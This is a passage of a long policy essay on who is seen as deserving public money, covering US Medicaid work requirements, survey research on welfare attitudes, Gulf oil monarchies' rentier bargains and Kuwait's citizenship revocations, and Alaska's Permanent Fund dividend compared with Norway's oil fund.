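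The latest dispute concerns Medicaid. Under a law President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, most adults who qualify through the program's expansion to people just above the old income limits must work, study or volunteer 80 hours a month to keep their coverage. Parents of children under fourteen and people judged medically frail are exempt. States must begin by January 1, 2027, although the health secretary may give some until the end of 2028. Nebraska announced that it would start in May 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the requirement would leave about five million more people uninsured by 2034.

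Medicaid is an odd place for a rule against idleness, because health insurance doesn't give people money to live on. When Arkansas tried a similar work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage before a court stopped it. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) found that more than 95 percent of the people the state targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many seem to have lost their insurance because of paperwork.

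### How people decide who deserves help

Americans' support for poor relief depends heavily on how they imagine its recipients. In the mid-1980s, nearly two-thirds of General Social Survey respondents said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor," but only about a quarter said so when the question used the word "welfare."

In *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria people use to judge someone who needs help. The table lists them alongside what the 1834 commissioners and their witnesses thought of able-bodied paupers.

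| Criterion | People are readier to help someone who | The commissioners' view of the pauper |
|---|---|---|
| Control | could not avoid being in need | He could find work but prefers the parish |
| Attitude | is grateful and cooperative | He demands relief as a right |
| Reciprocity | has contributed or will do so | He does as little work as he can |
| Identity | belongs to their own group | He comes from a lower class |
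| Need | is badly off | He may live better than an honest laborer |

The elderly do well on most of these criteria. In 2006, van Oorschot compared survey answers from 23 European countries and found that people nearly everywhere were most concerned about the elderly, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least about immigrants. Respondents were not asked whether property owners deserved their income.

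The Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen thinks two of these judgments, about effort and luck, come so easily to people that they can override political culture. He and Lene Aarøe tested this in *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), with representative samples of about 1,000 people each in Denmark and the United States. Everyone read about a man on welfare and said whether the rules should be stricter for people like him. One group learned nothing else about him. Another read that he was fit and healthy but had never had a regular job and was not motivated to get one. A third read that he had always worked until he was injured on the job and was very motivated to return.

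Given no further details about the man, Danes were more generous than Americans. But when people read two sentences about him, the responses from the two countries were statistically indistinguishable. Both Danes and Americans wanted to be strict if he was lazy and lenient if he was injured. When asked what came to mind about welfare recipients, Americans had been more likely to mention laziness and Danes bad luck. The two nations seem to have disagreed mainly about what the typical recipient was like.

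We cannot tell from the experiment how much the injury mattered by itself, because the unlucky man also had a good work record and wanted his job back. It therefore leaves open how people would treat someone who is unlucky and has no work record.

### When joblessness is nobody's fault

If AI eliminated most jobs, the unemployed should seem deserving by van Oorschot's criterion of control, since they would not have chosen to be replaced by machines. But voters would have to recognize why these people had lost their jobs, and the commissioners of 1834 missed the causes of unemployment in their own time. By the 1820s many laborers in southeast England could find no work in winter, which Block and Somers attribute to the slump after the Napoleonic Wars, the decline of village industries and the spread of threshing machines. The commissioners concluded instead that parish relief had ruined the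 laborers' characters.

The cause of unemployment was more widely understood during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a bill that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and once it became law many people received more than they had earned at work. By the summer of 2021 employers were advertising jobs again, and about half the states had decided to end a smaller federal supplement early. Most of their governors argued that it kept people from working. The recipients had lost their jobs in the same way as before, but they now appeared able to choose whether to work.

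Survey experiments on automation are not very encouraging either. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) had Americans read about layoffs and varied the cause among new technology, falling demand, bad management and foreign competition. Only bad management made people want larger payments to those who had lost their jobs. Baobao Zhang, in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), told American workers about the threat of automation in three experiments. This convinced them that automation endangered jobs but did not change their views on welfare. People may sympathize more easily with a laid-off worker when they can blame a bad manager. Both studies predate today's AI agents, and their participants were imagining ordinary layoffs in an economy with plenty of other jobs, so opinion could well shift if unemployment became widespread and lasting.

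A long period without jobs would also make some of the criteria harder to meet. A fifty-year-old accountant could point to decades of work and taxes, but her daughter, leaving college after AI had taken over most entry-level jobs, could not. The daughter could send out applications to prove that she was trying, but this would become a formality once employers had stopped hiring. Governments could accept other kinds of effort, as the Medicaid law does with study and volunteering, though officials would then have to decide what counted and check that people had done it. With a universal payment, she would not have to prove anything to officials, but taxpayers might still ask what she had done to deserve it when they voted on its size.

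## How do oil monarchies keep the loyalty of citizens they barely tax?

Citizens of the six oil monarchies on the Persian Gulf (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates) receive a great deal of public money without having to prove they are poor, and accepting it carries little of the shame of poor relief. Political scientists have usually explained this arrangement as a trade in which rulers share the oil money and citizens leave politics to the rulers, but that is only part of the explanation. Some oil-rich rulers elsewhere have kept nearly everything for themselves, and Kuwaitis elected a combative parliament for decades while living on oil.

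### A state that spends without taxing

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of a rentier state in 1970, to describe countries such as Iran that regularly received large rents from abroad. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the fullest definition. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, listed four features:

- Rents make up most of the economy's income.
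- They come from abroad.
- Only a few people work to produce them.
- The government collects most of them.

It matters most that the rent comes from abroad. A landlord's rent comes out of what his tenants grow, so a country that lives on domestic rent still needs productive farmers, but oil sold abroad brings in money even if every other business at home is failing. Beblawi wrote that in the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue, while no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labor force worked in producing and distributing it.

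Giacomo Luciani distinguished states that live off their own economies from allocating states, which distribute income from outside. He argued that an allocating state does not need an economic policy because "all it needs is an expenditure policy" (quoted in Gray, *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*).

The political part of the theory follows from the lack of taxes. A ruler who needs taxes needs people to earn money, report it and hand it over, and those people can ask for something in return. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war. A ruler with oil does not face that problem. Beblawi thought Gulf citizens demanded less say in government because they paid almost no tax, and he described the typical Gulf budget as a promise to spend on the population while collecting almost nothing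 from it.

This bargain is unwritten, so it is hard to tell whether it exists. Citizens may keep quiet because they are grateful, because they think the monarchy is legitimate, or because they fear the police, which oil money also funds. Iran, Mahdavy's own country, is an awkward case because Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979, when the government was receiving far more oil money than it had in 1970. Gray concludes that Gulf governments avoid democracy but cannot simply pay people and then ignore them, and still have to respond to complaints about jobs, corruption and religion. Cross-country studies of oil and democracy have not settled how much of citizens' quiet is due to the money.

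### Salaries, houses and electricity

Gulf governments give out most of their oil money in forms other than a plain dividend, most commonly government jobs. About four in five working Kuwaitis work for the state, and the proportion in Qatar is similar. Beblawi observed that any citizen without other work could reasonably expect a government post, and that civil servants tended to see their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Some of these people are surgeons and teachers who work hard, but many posts exist mainly to give someone a job. Iraq, which is not a monarchy, does the same on a large scale. Daoud (2026) reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that Iraq's government employs about 40 percent of the workforce at twice the private sector's pay, and calls this a blunt and inefficient way of distributing oil income.

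A universal cash payment would be simpler, and Daoud has argued for one, but a salary has advantages for both the employee and the government. The employee gets a title, an office, and what looks like labor income, so he doesn't have to explain what he did to deserve the money. The government decides whom to hire and promote, which gives it power over employees that it would not have over people who all received the same dividend by right.

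Housing and electricity are the other large benefits. A married Kuwaiti man can apply for a subsidized house or plot, with an interest-free building loan of 70,000 dinars (about $230,000), although families have often waited more than ten years. For half a century from 1966, Kuwait charged households 2 fils (less than one American cent) per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The annual bill for a big air-conditioned villa using 100,000 kilowatt-hours would have been 200 dinars (about $650), compared with around $17,000 at recent American household prices. Qatar has charged its citizens nothing for electricity or water at home.

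This kind of subsidy gives most to people with the biggest houses, and land purchases favored prominent families even more. Kuwait's ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, wanted these families to have a stake in the new state, so in the early 1950s he began buying their land at prices that, Beblawi wrote, had little to do with its market value. Saudi kings gave land away, and when recipients sold it, the government was often the most generous buyer.

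Kuwait also protected citizens who speculated in stocks. When a stock market bubble burst in 1982, the government compensated only "small" investors, but that category included people who were owed up to 2 million dinars, then worth $6.75 million.

### The people who do the work

Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). In Qatar, citizens are little more than a tenth of the population. Foreigners do most of the building, cleaning, driving and nursing, and much of the engineering. Beblawi pointed out that these workers, unlike citizens, are paid for what they produce, yet remain "part of the labor force but not of the society."

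Some citizens collect a second rent from foreigners. Beblawi described the *kafil*, or sponsor, a citizen who lends his name to a foreigner's business because the law reserves most trades for nationals. A foreign mechanic might run a garage by himself and give a fifth of the takings to a sponsor who never visits it. Beblawi concluded that citizenship had become "a sort of financial asset." This was nearly literal for a time in Kuwait. When the government set aside shares in new companies for every citizen, people who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them, along with their citizenship certificates as proof.

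When citizenship pays this well, citizens have a reason to keep others out. Beblawi found that governments restricted foreigners more tightly in the rich 1970s than in the poorer 1960s, even while politicians praised Arab unity. Athens had similarly narrowed its citizenship when it was most prosperous.

The division also weakens labor as a political force. A government can deport foreign workers who strike, and most citizens hold jobs that the economy could do without for a while. One exception came in April 2016, when Kuwaiti oil workers struck for three days against planned changes to their pay and oil output fell by more than half.

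### Why rulers share at all

Economists who model rulers mathematically often predict that a ruler whom oil frees from depending on taxpayers will keep the money, because oil income does not depend on healthy workers and because educated subjects may be harder to control. Rentier state theorists expected him to share it. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, tried to find out when each prediction holds.

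Oman and Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, both had slightly more than $8,000 in resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each a single autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle controlled the oil wealth, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

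Oman started out much like Equatorial Guinea. Its ruler in the 1960s, Sultan Said, began to receive oil money but refused to spend it on his people. The 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Said told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people."

Meanwhile, a rebellion that had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 turned Marxist and set out to overthrow the sultan and the neighboring sheikhs. Another group began organizing in the north in 1969. British officials doubted that Said could last beyond 1971, and in July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos could pay for both schools and the army because the budget had grown far larger. Defense and security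 still took 45 percent of it in 1975, and a year later his army defeated the rebels.

Oil alone evidently does not explain Oman's generous welfare spending, since Said had oil too. But Said and his son differed in temperament as well as in the danger they faced, and the British had been urging development for years. Eibl and Hertog report that other Arabian monarchies also expanded welfare after threats from radical movements, including some with no coup and no colonial power in place. They then looked for the same pattern worldwide.

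For each country where a large movement seriously threatened the regime, the study estimated how health and schooling would have developed without that movement. The method, called generalized synthetic control, first finds trends shared by countries that had no such movement. It then measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat appeared, and uses this to project the country's later path. The estimated effect of the threat is the difference between the actual outcome and the projection.

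Eibl and Hertog counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 in oil rents per person. They also separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to break away from it. Over the fifteen years after a threat appeared, they found the following:

| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the central government | More equal access to health care and education, and higher secondary enrollment | No consistent effect |
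| Break away | No consistent effect | Mostly worse outcomes |

In oil-rich countries facing movements that sought to take over the central government, secondary enrollment ended up about 15 points higher. Eibl and Hertog argue that separatists do not have the same effect because a ruler cannot satisfy a demand for independence by building clinics. Rulers without oil may also want to win people over, but they have to pay for soldiers first. Repression rose after every kind of threat, so oil-rich rulers seem to have used welfare in addition to force.

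A second statistical method gave broadly the same result for oil-rich countries, though the effect on access to education was less reliable and the results for primary schooling were unclear under both methods. The effect appears only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution. Other movements were too few and too varied to support a firm conclusion. Movements do not arise at random, so countries with a strong opposition may differ from others in ways the statistics miss. The study also measured health and schooling but not public jobs, land or cheap electricity, which make up much of what Gulf citizens receive. Its explanation is still better than oil alone, since it accounts for both Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

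The leftist movements that had threatened Oman's government had virtually disappeared by the end of the 1970s, but it kept providing schools and hospitals. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting an established benefit gives opponents something to rally around. Samurai lost their stipends when they could no longer defend them, but they were a small minority, whereas nearly every Omani family uses the schools.

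Oil monarchies have responded to new threats by spending more. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 public jobs and a monthly payment to the unemployed, and the Saudi king announced spending of about $130 billion. Spending did not always prevent protests. Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) a few days before protests began, but large crowds still came out. The monarchy survived with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces.

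Rulers and rebels also disagreed about who owned the oil money. A charter that Omani and Bahraini opposition groups drafted in 1966 demanded that the people benefit from their "own material resources," which is close to Paine's claim that landowners owed the public a rent. The sultan provided much of what the rebels had asked for, but he did not concede that Omanis had a right to decide how to spend the money. Beblawi saw the same attitude across the Gulf, where even ordinary public services seemed partly a favor from the ruler.

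### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait had a rentier economy, but its politics were not as quiet as the theory predicts. Oil supplied 93 percent of government revenue in the 2007/8 fiscal year, up from 89 percent four years earlier, according to al Khouri's *Kuwait* (2008). Yet 70 percent of voters turned out for the May 2008 election, and members of parliament summoned ministers to answer questions about corruption. In 2006 parliament voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule.

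Kuwait's parliament had roots older than the oil money. Before oil, the country's rulers depended on payments from merchants, who set up an elected council in 1938 and tried to take control of the state's revenue. The ruler closed it within months. In 1962 Abdullah al-Salim, the ruler who had bought the merchants' land, agreed to a constitution with an elected parliament. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that he agreed largely because Iraq had claimed Kuwait the year before and he needed his people's support. On this view, a threat made the ruler share, as in Oman, but Kuwait's ruler shared some power as well as money.

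Kuwaitis never had the power to choose their government. The emir appointed the prime minister, and political parties had no legal status. But members of parliament could question and dismiss individual ministers and block laws, and they often used these powers to protect citizens' benefits. In 2016, when the government wanted to charge more for electricity, parliament agreed to raise prices for businesses and for apartments, where mostly foreigners live, but exempted citizens' homes. For years it also refused to renew the government's authority to borrow.

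Emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved parliament on May 10, 2024, before the members elected in April had held their first session. He suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since used decrees to authorize its own borrowing and impose a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinational companies.

Kuwait's emir could govern without parliament because he did not need its vote to collect oil revenue, whereas Charles I would have run out of money before long. The theory therefore explains the end of Kuwait's parliament better than its existence. But earlier emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, and elections eventually resumed both times, the second time after Iraq's invasion had again left the ruling family in need of support.

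### Withdrawing citizenship

Kuwait has also been reducing the number of people entitled to a share. The emir complained about past grants of citizenship in his first speech to parliament, four days after taking office in December 2023, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. In March 2024 the government took citizenship away from eleven people, including the founder of an Islamist party. The numbers rose quickly after parliament closed.

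The Kuwaiti government stopped publishing regular figures on citizenship revocations in September 2025, and nobody outside it has a reliable total. The New Arab's *Who truly belongs?* (2026) put the total above 35,000 in January 2026, while bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* gives more than 50,000. At least 26,000 of the people in the higher count were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. That count would be about 3 percent of all citizens.

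Officials say they are correcting fraud, such as invented family lines and false claims of residence. Some cases may well be fraudulent, since citizenship is worth so much. But fraud does not easily explain why tens of thousands of wives lost their citizenship, or why a July 2026 decree took it from five activists in exile, as GC4HR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026) reported. Saving money is also a weak explanation, because removing 3 percent of claimants leaves only about 3 percent more for each of the rest.

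A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship can also lose a claim to housing, a state job and the right to live in the country. Blackstone worried about pensioners because a king could stop their income. Kuwait's government can also decide that a recipient was never a citizen. Athens let a rejected applicant appeal to a court, but according to the human rights group GC4HR, Kuwait's revised nationality law of May 2026 gives officials broad power to withdraw citizenship and gives people only limited means of challenging the decision in court.

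In August 2026 another decree barred naturalized Kuwaitis from voting or standing for office, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). Parliament is suspended, so the decree will matter only if elections resume. In October the government revoked the citizenship of 415 more people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

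### Cutting benefits and introducing taxes

The bargain becomes more expensive as the population grows. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled in the thirty years after 1980, and Gray notes that even the boom of 2003 to 2008 did not bring oil income per person back to its 1970s level. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments had to economize. At least nine in the Middle East trimmed energy subsidies, according to Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East*. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also introduced a 5 percent value-added tax, a tax on most purchases, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 percent in 2020.

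Taxation has not brought Saudis a share in government, which suggests that it does not reliably lead to representation. Nobody can tell how many Saudis want a share, because the government imprisons people who criticize it. The government has been cautious about cutting pay, though. It canceled many public employees' bonuses in September 2016 and restored them seven months later.

The new taxes are still small. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that Gulf governments collect less than 5 percent of national output in tax, compared with about 25 percent in rich countries. Rulers also present the taxes as a way of charging foreigners. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia said the government would recover money that had benefited foreigners and could spend it on schools or citizens' salaries. In 2024 Kuwait was planning to raise fuel prices for foreigners only.

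In June 2025 Oman's Sultan Haitham decreed the Gulf's first personal income tax, to begin in 2028. It will take 5 percent of income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, and officials expected about 1 percent of the population to pay. The government has reason to be cautious about taxing more people. In May 2021, a month after it introduced a value-added tax, unemployed Omanis protested in several towns, and the sultan ordered the creation of up to 32,000 jobs.

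Citizens value some benefits more than others. In *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending. Services open to every citizen mattered more for upholding the bargain than private favors, which go disproportionately to the elite. A ruler would therefore probably anger the public less by cutting land deals for prominent families than by closing hospitals, though those families might be better able to hurt him. But the Qataris were ranking benefits in one of the world's richest countries, and it is hard to predict from their answers what people would do if they lost a benefit they depended on.

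Despite the reforms, the region still depends heavily on oil. Daoud uses IMF estimates of the oil price Gulf countries need to cover their imports and the money foreign workers send home. The average across the six economies rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. Governments hope that income from their sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, will eventually replace oil revenue. Daoud considers this income another rent, because it too comes from abroad, goes to the government and needs few citizens to produce it. Norway has a larger fund, but it already taxed its people and let them vote when it created the fund.

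The war with Iran in early 2026 threatened some Gulf budgets more than others. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain ship their oil and gas exports through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran borders. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can send part of their oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait, where Oman's main ports also are. A country that can ship only half its oil needs the price to double to earn the same revenue, while one that can ship all of it gains from any price increase.

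A government with savings can survive such a loss. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, the exiled government lost its oil income but used its foreign investments to support citizens abroad. Bahrain has no comparable fund, and in 2018 it needed a $10 billion rescue from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates to keep paying its bills.

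## What has kept resource dividends going, and what has worn them down?

Like the Gulf monarchies, Alaska has lived on oil revenue while barely taxing its residents. But it pays part of that revenue as a yearly dividend, and the recipients can vote out the politicians who set the amount. Alaskans have protected the savings behind the dividend better than the dividend itself. The Permanent Fund, the state's sovereign wealth fund, reached $91.9 billion in 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation.

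### Why Alaska pays cash

Jay Hammond, the governor who created the dividend, had first proposed one for a fishing district. In *Diapering the Devil*, Hammond (2012) recalled that when he managed Bristol Bay Borough in the 1960s, residents earned only 3 percent of the money made from fishing there. He wanted to tax every catch at 3 percent, so that outsiders would pay $97 of every $100 in tax. The borough would invest the proceeds and give each resident one dividend-earning share a year. Voters rejected the tax twice, then accepted it when he replaced the shares with a promise to abolish property taxes on their homes. The borough soon had a high school and a sewer system, but Hammond regretted that officials rather than residents had decided how to spend the money.

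After he became governor in 1974, he persuaded the Legislature to double a tax on natural gas and give residents a $150 income tax credit in return. Almost nobody remembered the credit, so he decided to pay the next dividend by check.

By then legislators had already spent a $900 million windfall from oil leases at Prudhoe Bay, in the far north. Hammond wanted the state to invest half of its later oil income and pay residents half of the earnings, mainly because he expected dividends to create a "militant ring" of recipients who would stop politicians from raiding the savings. He also wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed," because small groups had been very good at getting subsidies at everyone else's expense. In one year, he wrote, the state lost more on cheap loans to 6 percent of its people than it paid out in dividends.

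Hammond also appealed to common ownership. Alaska's constitution tells the Legislature to develop the state's resources "for the maximum benefit of its people," which he took to mean that the people owned them. He considered paying for health insurance or heating instead of giving cash, but many people already had insurance, and cash let each person choose.

Researchers have since recommended dividends to other oil producers as protection against the resource curse, the harm that resource wealth, especially oil, is said to do to a country's growth, government or peace. Hammond, Goldsmith and colleagues describe the recipients as a constituency that keeps a check on how the government manages the money.

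Legislators gave Hammond only part of what he asked for. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income into the Permanent Fund. The amendment left out severance taxes on oil production, which brought in about half of the state's oil income. The state cannot spend the fund's principal unless voters amend the constitution again. Hammond also wanted the amendment to guarantee a dividend, but he knew the Legislature would never pass one that did. The Legislature created the dividend by ordinary law in 1980, after he threatened to call legislators back into special session and strip their favorite projects from the budget.

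### Why every Alaskan receives the same amount

Hammond had wanted long-time residents to receive more than newcomers because he believed they had owned the oil for longer. Under the 1980 law, each adult would get $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had lived there throughout would receive $1,050. Hammond also thought that few people would move to Alaska for a payment that started at $50.

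Ron and Penny Zobel, who had arrived in 1978, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 8–1 in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Alaska had argued that the scale encouraged people to stay, but the Court answered that paying people for the years since 1959 could not influence where they had lived in those years. The state also argued that residents who expected to share equally with newcomers would demand quick, risky profits before their shares were diluted. The Court replied that this could at most justify shares that grew with future years of residence.

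Alaska's remaining argument was that long-time residents had contributed more to the state. The Court held that a state may not distribute benefits on that basis, because it could then also set university tuition, taxes or access to public jobs by length of residence. The claim about contribution was also weak. One representative had pointed out during the legislative debate that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

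Hammond thought the ruling irrational. He pointed out that by their twenty-first year in Alaska, newcomers would have collected far more in total than the old-timers had by theirs. But he conceded that the ruling probably made the fund safer, because it greatly increased the number of recipients. In 1982 the state paid $1,000 to every eligible resident, including children, much as Spence had wanted parishes to include babies in their payments.

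Newcomers to Alaska now qualify after one full calendar year, whereas a foreigner can work in Kuwait for decades without gaining a share. Equal payments revived Hammond's fear that the dividend would attract "freeloaders," but few people could live on it, and economists have found no fall in overall employment.

### How politicians came to set the amount

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that the Legislature adopted after the Zobel case:

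1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21 percent of the total.
2. Set aside half of the result for dividends.
3. Divide that half by the number of eligible residents.

For example, if the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the total would be $20 billion. Twenty-one percent of that is $4.2 billion, and half of the $4.2 billion, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each. Using a five-year total keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the dividend.

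Politicians followed the formula for more than thirty years, and Hammond's militant ring worked as he had hoped. The law let the Legislature spend the other half of the earnings, but legislators were afraid to touch it. In 1999 they asked voters whether they could use some of it to balance the budget, and 83 percent said no.

Alaska could afford to leave the Permanent Fund's earnings alone while oil paid for nearly everything else. The Legislature repealed the income tax in 1980, and petroleum supplied 89 percent of state revenue in 1981. But oil production fell by more than three-quarters between 1988 and the early 2020s, and prices collapsed in 2014. In 2016 the Legislature appropriated $1.362 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each Alaskan received $1,022.

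One current and two former legislators argued in court that the formula operated automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. They lost because Alaska's constitution forbids reserving revenue for a special purpose. Its framers wanted each Legislature to keep control of spending. The judges decided that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the Permanent Fund, but not for income coming out of it. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year. The governor can reduce that appropriation, and legislators need a three-fourths vote to override the veto.

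In 2018 Walker and the Legislature spent the fund's earnings on public services for the first time in its roughly forty-year history, according to the Peninsula Clarion. The state now draws up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year and divides the money between dividends and services. In the year to June 2026, the fund provided $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend as they choose. The old formula is still law, but the Legislature does not follow it.

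Voters have not settled the matter. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend. His first budget combined dividends of $3,000 with deep spending cuts that critics said he had not advertised during the campaign, according to Alaska Public Media (2019). Voters reelected him in 2022, when high oil prices allowed a payment of $3,280. But they also kept electing legislators who would not cut services enough to pay the full amount every year. Dunleavy proposed the full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the Legislature rejected every one, as Sabbatini (2026), in *First the House budget had no PFD*, reported. ("PFD" is the usual abbreviation for the dividend.)

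### What a full dividend would have cost in 2026

Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Fortune (2025) described one mother whose family's three checks would cover a $2,600 bill and leave some money for her two sons. For 2026, Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,650. The costs below come from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *2026 Legislature* (2026).

| Version of the budget | Dividend per person | Total cost |
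|---|---|---|
| Governor | About $3,650 | $2,366 million |
| House | $1,500 | $992 million |
| Senate and final law | $1,000 | $674 million |

The final budget added a separate "energy relief" payment of $200. The state began paying the combined $1,200 to nearly 600,000 residents on October 1, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026).

Choosing a $1,000 dividend over Governor Dunleavy's version saved $1.69 billion. The energy payment would have used about $135 million of that if it went to the same number of people. Most of the saving went to avoiding the $1.5 billion deficit in Dunleavy's budget, which would have drained more than half of the state's main reserve, so schools and other services did not receive an extra $1.69 billion. Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that schools got up to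 an additional $144 million. They would get all of it only if oil averaged more than $98 a barrel until the end of June, according to KTOO's *Lawmakers land on $1,200 payout, as they negotiate AKLNG bill* (2026).

At one point the House Finance Committee voted 6 to 5 for a full dividend, although most of the money would have come from the reserve, which legislators can tap only with a three-fourths vote in both chambers. Co-chair Neal Foster supported the plan because "this is the people's money." Calvin Schrage, another co-chair, called it disingenuous because the legislature lacked the votes to pay for it. Both could have been right, because even if the people own the money, someone still has to decide how much of it to spend collectively.

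### Who loses when the dividend shrinks

A lower dividend costs every resident the same amount, so it takes a bigger share of a poor family's income. If the dividend falls from $3,650 to $1,000, a family of four loses $10,600. A flat income tax that raised the $1.69 billion saved by this cut would take roughly 3 percent of Alaskans' personal income, or about $1,500 from a family earning $50,000. The tax would cost a family of four more than the dividend cut only if the family earned more than about $350,000. People who work in Alaska but live elsewhere would also pay the tax, though they lose nothing when the dividend falls.

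Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, therefore sees the cuts as a way of protecting richer residents, nonresidents and oil companies from taxes. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026), he also points out that most families have little property income. In 2024 the middle fifth of American households averaged about $1,300 from interest, shareholders' dividends, rent and similar sources, compared with $10,200 for the richest fifth. A full dividend would have given a family of four $14,600.

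Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage also found, in 2016, that cutting dividends would hurt low-income residents more than other ways of closing the deficit. But that comparison matters only if the state would introduce the tax. If it closed schools or clinics instead, many of the same families could be worse off even with a larger dividend.

### Attempts at a lasting settlement

Several politicians have tried to put the dividend in the constitution, where a governor could not veto it. Dunleavy and a bipartisan group of legislators proposed this in 2021, according to Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in Constitution* (2021). Their proposal failed, as did earlier and later attempts. An amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the Legislature and a majority of voters. Legislators have little reason to give up control of money they need for the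 budget.

The next governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, also plans to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. According to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), he has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a deal that included a new formula and new revenue. A legislative working group he helped lead in 2021 recommended giving residents half of each year's draw. Keithley calculates that this would average 29 percent less than the old formula between the 2028 and 2036 budget years. Half of last year's $3.8 billion draw would still be $1.9 billion, almost three times the cost of the 2026 dividend.

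Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). Supporters of the plan wrote in the Juneau Independent that it would cost $6.5 billion, or about 7.5 percent of the fund, and that all later draws could then go to public services.

Japan had bought out its samurai in a similar way, with bonds worth five to fourteen years of income. Walker, who was not elected, offered $10,000, which equaled ten years of the 2025 dividend but less than three years of the full one. Invested at 5 percent, it would yield $500 a year. The plan would also be hard to reconcile with common ownership, because Alaskans born after the buyout would benefit from the services but receive no payment for their share.

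### Norway's fund without checks

Norway's oil fund is about twenty times the size of Alaska's, but it pays nothing to individuals. The government puts all its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests only abroad. Parliament then transfers back enough to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue.

A rule adopted in 2001 limits that gap, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4 percent of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. If the fund holds 20 trillion kroner, the government can spend 600 billion in a normal year, or roughly $11,000 for each Norwegian. It may spend more in a recession and is supposed to spend less in a boom. If the fund earns the expected return, the country can keep spending at this rate indefinitely without reducing the fund's value after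 inflation.

Norway's rule is a political agreement that a simple majority in parliament could abandon. Alaska gives its fund's principal much stronger legal protection. Norway therefore depends more on voters' acceptance, which has several plausible explanations. Nearly everyone uses the hospitals, schools and pensions that the money helps pay for. Norwegians pay high taxes, so they have reason to watch how the government spends, and they tend to trust it. Many politicians also worried that spending the oil money quickly would raise wages and prices and drive other exporters out of business, as had begun to happen in the 1970s.

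The Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, and it became the second-largest party in parliament. But when it entered the government in 2013, it kept the agreed spending rule, and its own finance minister was in charge when the limit fell to 3 percent.

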